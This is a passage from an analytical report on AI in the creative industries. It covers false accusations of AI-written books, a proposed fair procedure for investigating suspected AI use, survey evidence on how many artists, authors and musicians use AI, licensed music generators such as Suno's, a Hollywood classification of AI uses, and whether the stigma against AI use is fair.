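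Two of the books that reviewers accused of being AI-generated came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so those accusations were almost certainly false. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" has become a way of calling a book formulaic. Of the 36 reviews that clearly made the accusation, seven offered no evidence and fifteen relied mainly on prose style or shallow content. Only seven relied mainly on something easier to check, such as AI-looking pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

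Suspicions of AI use are worth taking seriously when several reviewers cite separate, concrete evidence. If they all dislike the same similes, they may share a taste or have read the same Reddit thread. Even people who look carefully make many mistakes, at least with pictures. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-generated and were right only about 62% of the time.

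Dibia found no sign that books accused of AI use had worse sales ranks. The book with the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars. But the sample contained only bestsellers, so it would have excluded any book that suspicion had kept from becoming one.

### Who carries the risk

An accuser on social media risks little, while the accused may lose a contract or a career. New authors are the most vulnerable because they have no earlier books to point to and may not have kept drafts. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that authors who did not use AI will "inevitably" be accused, and asked how they could prove that their writing is human.

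The risk of a false accusation may also depend on race. Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called the pattern racism. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors misclassified writing by non-native English speakers, but NPR reports that most studies of the detector Pangram have not found this problem. Even a fair detector could produce unequal results, because people choose whose work to scan. If they test every African prizewinner and few white British ones, nearly all the false alarms will involve African writers.

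Those who favour checking reasonably reply that honest creators also lose when nobody checks. If an undetected AI story wins a prize, it takes the money and attention from somebody who wrote their own. *The Atlantic* argued that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right. In the market Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, books with substantial AI text went from almost no share of sales in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and none disclosed whether they contained AI text. Over roughly the same period, early revenue per novel with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres. AI may not have caused all of that fall, but the fall gives human novelists a reason to want enforcement.

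Both sides can be right, because the harm comes largely from accusing people publicly before investigating. This usually happened in these cases, and the accused then had to undo an impression that readers had already formed.

### A fair procedure

An organisation should first tell the creator privately which passages or pictures it doubts, which rule she may have broken and what evidence it has, and give her perhaps two weeks to answer. A vague charge of "using AI" is hard to answer, because she may have used a chatbot for research under a rule that forbids only AI-written text.

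She should then be able to show her work in whatever form she produces it, such as layered files, a notebook or dictated fragments. Someone with no stake in the result should examine it, unlike the Chinese intermediaries who took bribes. A live demonstration should be voluntary and private. Passing is modest evidence in her favour, but refusing should not count against her, because many honest people would hate to draw or write in front of a judge.

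The standard of proof should depend on the penalty. Suppose a committee thinks that stripping an honest winner of a prize is nine times as bad as letting a dishonest one keep it. It should take the prize away only if it is more than 90% sure the winner was dishonest, because at 90% the expected harm is the same either way. If the two mistakes were equally bad, anything over 50% would be enough. Asking to see drafts does little harm, so a detector flag or a specific complaint from a reader justifies it.

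In the earlier table, a flag is right about 90% of the time when AI wrote 1% of the manuscripts and the false-alarm rate is 0.11%. With the measured rate of 0.02%, it is right 98% of the time. These figures are averages over all flagged authors, including those who have no drafts to show. A committee that can spend a few hours examining an author's drafts should do so instead of relying on the average, even though 98% seems to pass the test without any inquiry.

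Penalties should match what the inquiry established. An illustrator who generated one background without saying so could refund part of her fee and redraw it. An author whose editor secretly used AI could restore her earlier text, even if her contract makes her responsible for the breach. Cancelling a book or withdrawing a prize is appropriate when someone generated most of the work and lied about it. If the evidence remains unclear, the organisation can decline to publish without declaring anyone guilty.

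When an accusation was public, the finding should also be public, with enough of the evidence for outsiders to follow the reasoning. The Caine Prize came closest to this. From 2027, it will have a published process for such cases and AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers.

The Caine Prize took a month to investigate one short story, so no magazine could do the same for thousands of submissions. Magazines don't need to, because they can reject a work privately without giving a reason, which does the author far less damage than a public accusation. The full procedure can wait until the organisation has accepted a work, paid for it or given it a prize.

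## Making AI use acceptable at work and in the market

An accusation of using AI can ruin an illustrator only because her clients and colleagues disapprove of AI use. Many employers, software companies, record labels and creators would like that disapproval to fade, but they seldom campaign for this in public. Employers tell staff to use AI, clients ask for it, technology companies license and teach it, and some writers argue that the stigma is unfair.

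### Employers, clients and colleagues

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 visual artists. They recruited 35 through convention flyers and invitations from trusted artists, and the other 343 through Bluesky, Discord, Instagram and similar sites. This second group had to show a portfolio or other evidence that they were professionals. The researchers did not pay respondents. Three-quarters of respondents earned their living mainly from their art, and well over half were in the United States.

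Among respondents, 85% never use generative AI in their work and 88% never use image generators, but 45% come across other people's AI pictures daily in their practice. About a third said that bosses or clients encouraged AI use, a third said that they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Those who were discouraged were mostly freelancers and others who deal directly with clients, while encouragement was more common in ordinary jobs. One animator's employer pushed AI "to the point that it feels mandatory".

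In this sample, encouraging artists to use AI had limited success. Even if every artist who uses it belonged to the third who were encouraged, more than half of that third would still never use it. Freelancers can also pick clients who share their views, as one illustrator does, while employees have less choice of boss.

Most of the Chinese digital painters in *Where Does the Human End?* became more accepting of AI. The researchers recruited 17 of them in 2021, including 11 professionals, and interviewed them every year until 2025, when 14 took part. In 2022 many called AI pictures garbage. One felt out of touch because his colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat. By 2024 he said, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice." Another painter recalled a client asking almost casually whether her team used AI for concept sketches. The team was still arguing about it, but the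 client seemed to regard it as standard.

Disagreement over AI persisted as its use spread. In 2025, four of the 14 said that their communities had split into people who rejected AI and people who embraced it. One had muted three or four group chats because she was tired of both sides. Five reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. An illustrator who used to finish one concept drawing a week could now produce three or four a day, for about the same money, and her clients wanted more revisions because she was fast. Some painters kept part of the work for themselves, including one who let AI paint backgrounds but never a character's face.

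The study's records should be treated with some caution. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, counts 13 participants in 2025, while the later version counts 14. The earlier version also lists one game artist as having left after 2022, but the later one quotes him in 2025 on colleagues whose salary offers had halved. He may have come back, but his account shouldn't carry much weight until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

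Recruitment probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, since the survey may have attracted opponents of AI. The Chinese researchers chose their painters before image generators mattered much, so nobody could have joined because of an opinion formed in 2025. Country may also matter, since Chinese courts began ruling on AI images in 2023 and only three respondents to Jiang and colleagues' survey lived in East Asia.

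The kind of work seems to explain the difference better. Many of the Chinese painters worked in or near mobile games, web novels and comics, where studios reward speed. Many of the artists in the other survey sold to publishers or directly to fans, who often want to know that a person drew the picture. Within that survey, too, employees were encouraged to use AI, while freelancers were warned against it. If this is right, a survey of salaried game artists in America should produce results closer to those of the Chinese interviews, provided it doesn't recruit through networks of AI's opponents.

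Suppliers can also change what clients expect. One creative worker in *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation* (2025) described sending every client a policy on how the studio thinks AI should be used. The studio was approaching the point where a client "has to tell us not to use AI", so a client with no strong opinion would accept AI by saying nothing. Some clients accepted AI for early concepts but not in the finished work, and the studio agreed with them.

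### How many authors and musicians use it

Companies that sell services to creators have run most of the recent surveys. *How Authors Are Thinking About AI* comes from BookBub, a company that promotes books. Rowland (2025), in *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI*, reports a survey by his employer, LANDR, which sells AI music tools and distribution. The AI music company Moises paid for *Tools, not tricks* (2026). The music-technology magazine Sound On Sound and the audio company Sonarworks ran the survey behind *AI & Music Tech In 2026*. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* is an exception.

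| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | UK novelists | 33% |
| BookBub | 1,229 authors, 94% of whom have self-published | 45% |
| Moises | 1,525 musicians, about 80% of them recruited from its own users | 67% |
| Sound On Sound | More than 1,100 producers and other music makers | About 20% regularly, almost half experimentally |
| LANDR | More than 1,200 music makers | 87% |

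The highest figures come from the companies with the most to gain from them, and they count very different activities as AI use. Among the AI users in the Moises survey, 71% used it for stem separation, which splits a recording into vocals, drums and other parts, while 24% generated full songs. Those who generated songs made up about 16% of everyone surveyed, even though most respondents were already customers of an AI company. A musician who saw only the figure that 78% of professionals use AI might badly misjudge how many generate songs.

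Acceptance should make people willing to say that they use AI. In BookBub's survey, 74% of the authors who use AI don't tell their readers, which is about a third of all the authors who replied. Some of them aren't trying to hide it. The most common use was research, and one author compared not mentioning AI to not telling readers which grammar checker she used. But others do conceal their use. The novelist Coral Hart published more than 200 romances in a year with AI's help, and has taught more than 1,600 people to write novels with it. She does not disclose AI under her current pen names because of the stigma, according to a *New York Times* interview that Currier quotes.

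Musicians are equally wary. The music-technology company Cyanite found that more than 80% of musicians wanted disclosure, but only 7.5% fully trusted other artists to disclose honestly and 48% didn't trust them at all. The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"* relays a *Rolling Stone* report that leading producers and songwriters use AI generators widely but keep quiet for fear of a backlash. Young Guru, Jay-Z's sound engineer, estimates that more than half of sample-based hip-hop now relies on AI-generated imitations of old records. His figure is a guess, but he has less obvious reason to exaggerate than a company selling the software.

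Book sales offer evidence that doesn't depend on what authors admit. Using AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025 (*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, 2026). Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that a fifth of the self-published novels in a sample examined by Chakrabarty and colleagues contained substantial AI text, but those novels made up only about 12% of copies sold.

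These are shares of books, though, not authors. If one person publishes 200 AI novels in a year and 200 others each write one without AI, half the new books are AI-generated but only one author in 201 uses it. The number of AI titles is therefore a poor measure of how many novelists use AI. Readers may still benefit from these books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond the price they pay, by 7% in 2025, and find that AI had not displaced authors who were active before chatbots.

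### Licensed song generators

Licences are meant to remove the objection that AI companies took creators' work without asking. In BookBub's survey, 84% of authors who don't use AI gave ethics as a reason, and their most common complaint in the comments was about AI training on copyrighted books without payment. One said a model trained only on licensed work might change her mind.

The music generator Suno shows how a licence can work. Record companies, including Warner Music, sued it for training on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). On 9 September 2026 Suno released three new models developed with Warner, the record company BMG and the distributor Believe. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, confirmed that Suno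 would withdraw the older models (Music Business Worldwide, 2026, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*).

A songwriter can use the new models much as she used the old ones, by typing a description and getting a song. But Warner helped to build the new models, after calling the old ones illegal. Using the new models could help her get into the charts, because IFPI's principles require a lawful and properly authorised AI service. Tidal would still delete a wholly AI-generated song, because its ban makes no exception for licensed tools.

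Artists were offered a choice about taking part. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* describes music inspired by the licensed work of "participating artists". When Warner settled, it said artists and songwriters could decide whether AI songs used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. That gives singers some control over being imitated, but it is less clear that they can keep their recordings out of training. Session players have even less say because they seldom own the recordings they play on, and their union has sued record labels over AI licences.

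Two days after Suno's launch, Universal Music announced an AI music platform with ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices. In *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, Angelo (2026) describes such deals as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. He also sees them as a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious after playing with it.

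Record companies may be accepting AI music more because they have lost hope of stopping it than because they have changed their minds. Stenlund (2026), in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik*, writes that after long scepticism they now seem to feel forced to cooperate. They are also still suing. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Der KI-Round-up*, was still covering both licensing deals and waves of lawsuits in December. The lawsuits encourage licensing, since an AI company that fears a large court award has more reason to pay for a licence.

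Licensing may do less for illustrators who object to AI for other reasons, and it does nothing for an artist whose main complaint is that a generator took her job. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one graphic designer used Firefly, which Adobe promotes as trained on licensed and public-domain images, but an illustrator had stopped using Adobe's software entirely because she feared her clients' work would end up in its training data.

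### A framework from the film industry

Film studios, which employ writers, illustrators and composers, were using AI more openly and forming partnerships with AI start-ups by July 2026, according to The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been holding private meetings about AI with filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technology companies since November 2023. In August 2026, a gathering of 120 people produced the group's first public statement. Rushfield (2026), who attended the talks, published it in *First Look*.

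The statement asks Hollywood to stop treating all AI as one thing. Magpie summarises its three categories:

| Category | Typical use | Copyright, in the group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Utility techniques and embedded AI | Removing noise or enlarging a picture | Protected |
| Human generative workflows | An artist directs a model in detail, often after training it further on her own work | Protected |
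| Machine-generative | A prompt produces a voice, performance or story | Probably not protected |

The middle category matters most because it gives a respectable name to work made with generative AI under an artist's control. The group's example is Connie He's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. The film's team trained Google's image model further on original art and repeatedly revised the results. The categories could help unions and studios write contracts and credits, since "an artist corrected every frame" is easier to negotiate over than "no AI".

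However, the framework is not binding, and courts will decide what copyright protects. Artists who train a model further on their own paintings also still rely on the original model and its training data, so consent remains a problem. Google supplied the model for the example film, and one of its vice-presidents took part in the talks. Google gains if the middle category becomes acceptable, though that doesn't make the categories wrong.

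Audiences may draw the line elsewhere. A YouGov poll discussed by Duke University found people far less willing to accept AI that generates new characters and footage or replaces actors. An artist in the middle category may well be generating new footage, even if she directs it carefully. In the third category, Luccioni and LaCroix report that the first fully AI-generated feature released in cinemas, made in China, failed at the box office in October 2026, though one failure could have many causes.

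The film producer Woods (2026) points out in *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* that sound, digital cameras and computer-generated imagery all changed film without removing the need for creative vision. This is true of filmmaking as a whole, but sound also put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, so the comparison is less comforting to people in particular jobs.

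### Is the stigma fair?

One objection to "AI shaming", or mocking and reproaching people who use AI, is that it leads them to hide their use. Most of the research concerns students and office workers. Students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) felt ashamed of using AI even when their course allowed it, and one felt "caught red-handed" when a classmate noticed. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes employees who remove the signs of AI from their work, so colleagues never learn which uses help and which go wrong.

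Secrecy among illustrators probably feeds pluralistic ignorance in the same way, and it would prevent them from warning each other about bad tools.

Critics also say that stigma protects people with status. One marketing manager in the workplace study told newcomers not to rely on AI while they developed their skills, but thought it was fine for people with experience. Beginners do need practice, but this advice means that a junior colleague is considered lazy for doing what counts as good judgement in a senior one. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) notes that experienced workers can sometimes present AI use as sophisticated, while freelancers, who depend on clients' ratings, have more reason to hide it.

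Luccioni and LaCroix describe artists under pressure both to use AI to survive commercially and to avoid it to protect their reputations, with newcomers and nonwhite authors most exposed to suspicion. Though critical of the AI industry, they object to slogans against "AI" as a whole because such slogans make many different products look like a single, immensely powerful force, which is how AI companies like to advertise them. A campaign against unlicensed book covers would avoid this problem and would not target writers who use transcription programs.

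The argument about disability is harder to settle. In 2024 NaNoWriMo, which ran a popular novel-writing challenge, infuriated many writers, some of them disabled, by saying that condemning AI outright had ableist undertones. A writer who can't type for long may need software that others can do without, and rules can allow for this, as the Nebula Awards do for most accessibility tools. But a quarter of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues were disabled, and since 99% of the sample disliked generative AI, nearly all of the disabled artists must have disliked it. Jiang and colleagues add that freelance art can suit disabled people who struggle with office jobs, so these people may lose more than others if AI takes that work.

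*Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025) proposes to reduce stigma by teaching people about AI and treating its use as a skill. Many illustrators would answer that disapproval is their only sanction. Only 12% of the artists in the survey belonged to a union, and 57% felt that AI had weakened their own bargaining power. A freelancer can't strike or file a grievance, but she can refuse to recommend a colleague who undercuts her with AI. If artists stopped doing this, each would have less reason to avoid using AI, and fees could fall for all of them.

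The Chinese interviews partly support this reply. When AI became normal in the painters' workplaces, clients and employers took much of the gain, as the illustrator with the faster output found. But the interviews also show that disapproval has limits. These painters despised AI pictures in 2022, and many were using AI two years later because colleagues and deadlines left them little choice. Disapproval seems to work best when the buyer shares it, as many art directors in publishing do. If the buyer wants AI, disapproval mostly punishes other artists, who have the least power over the decision.

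There is reason to condemn AI use more narrowly. Illustrators could condemn a colleague who passes off a generated picture as her own painting without shaming one who tells her client that she used AI for a rough layout.

### Which means changed daily work

Pressure from colleagues, clients and employers is the best-supported explanation for the growing use of AI. The Chinese painters described what others expected of them in 2022 and their own growing use in 2023 and 2024, as we would expect if changing norms led to greater use. They gave each account in the year it concerned, so hindsight can't have changed the order. But there were only 17 painters, and image generators improved greatly over the same years, which may explain part of the increase.

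Training has reached many people, including Hart's 1,600 students and viewers of sessions such as Sundance Institute's *Behind the Short*, which Adobe sponsored. But attendance isn't evidence of what they did afterwards, and people who signed up for a course on AI novels would probably have tried writing one anyway. Suno's licences have changed the software its customers use, whatever they think about consent. But those customers were already generating songs, and there is still no evidence that licensing has won over musicians who used to refuse.

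Arguing against the stigma has been the least successful approach so far. AI use spread among authors and musicians while many of them hid it, so they evidently didn't wait for approval. The studio that sends its AI policy to every client comes closer to acceptance, because its clients know how it uses AI and keep hiring it.
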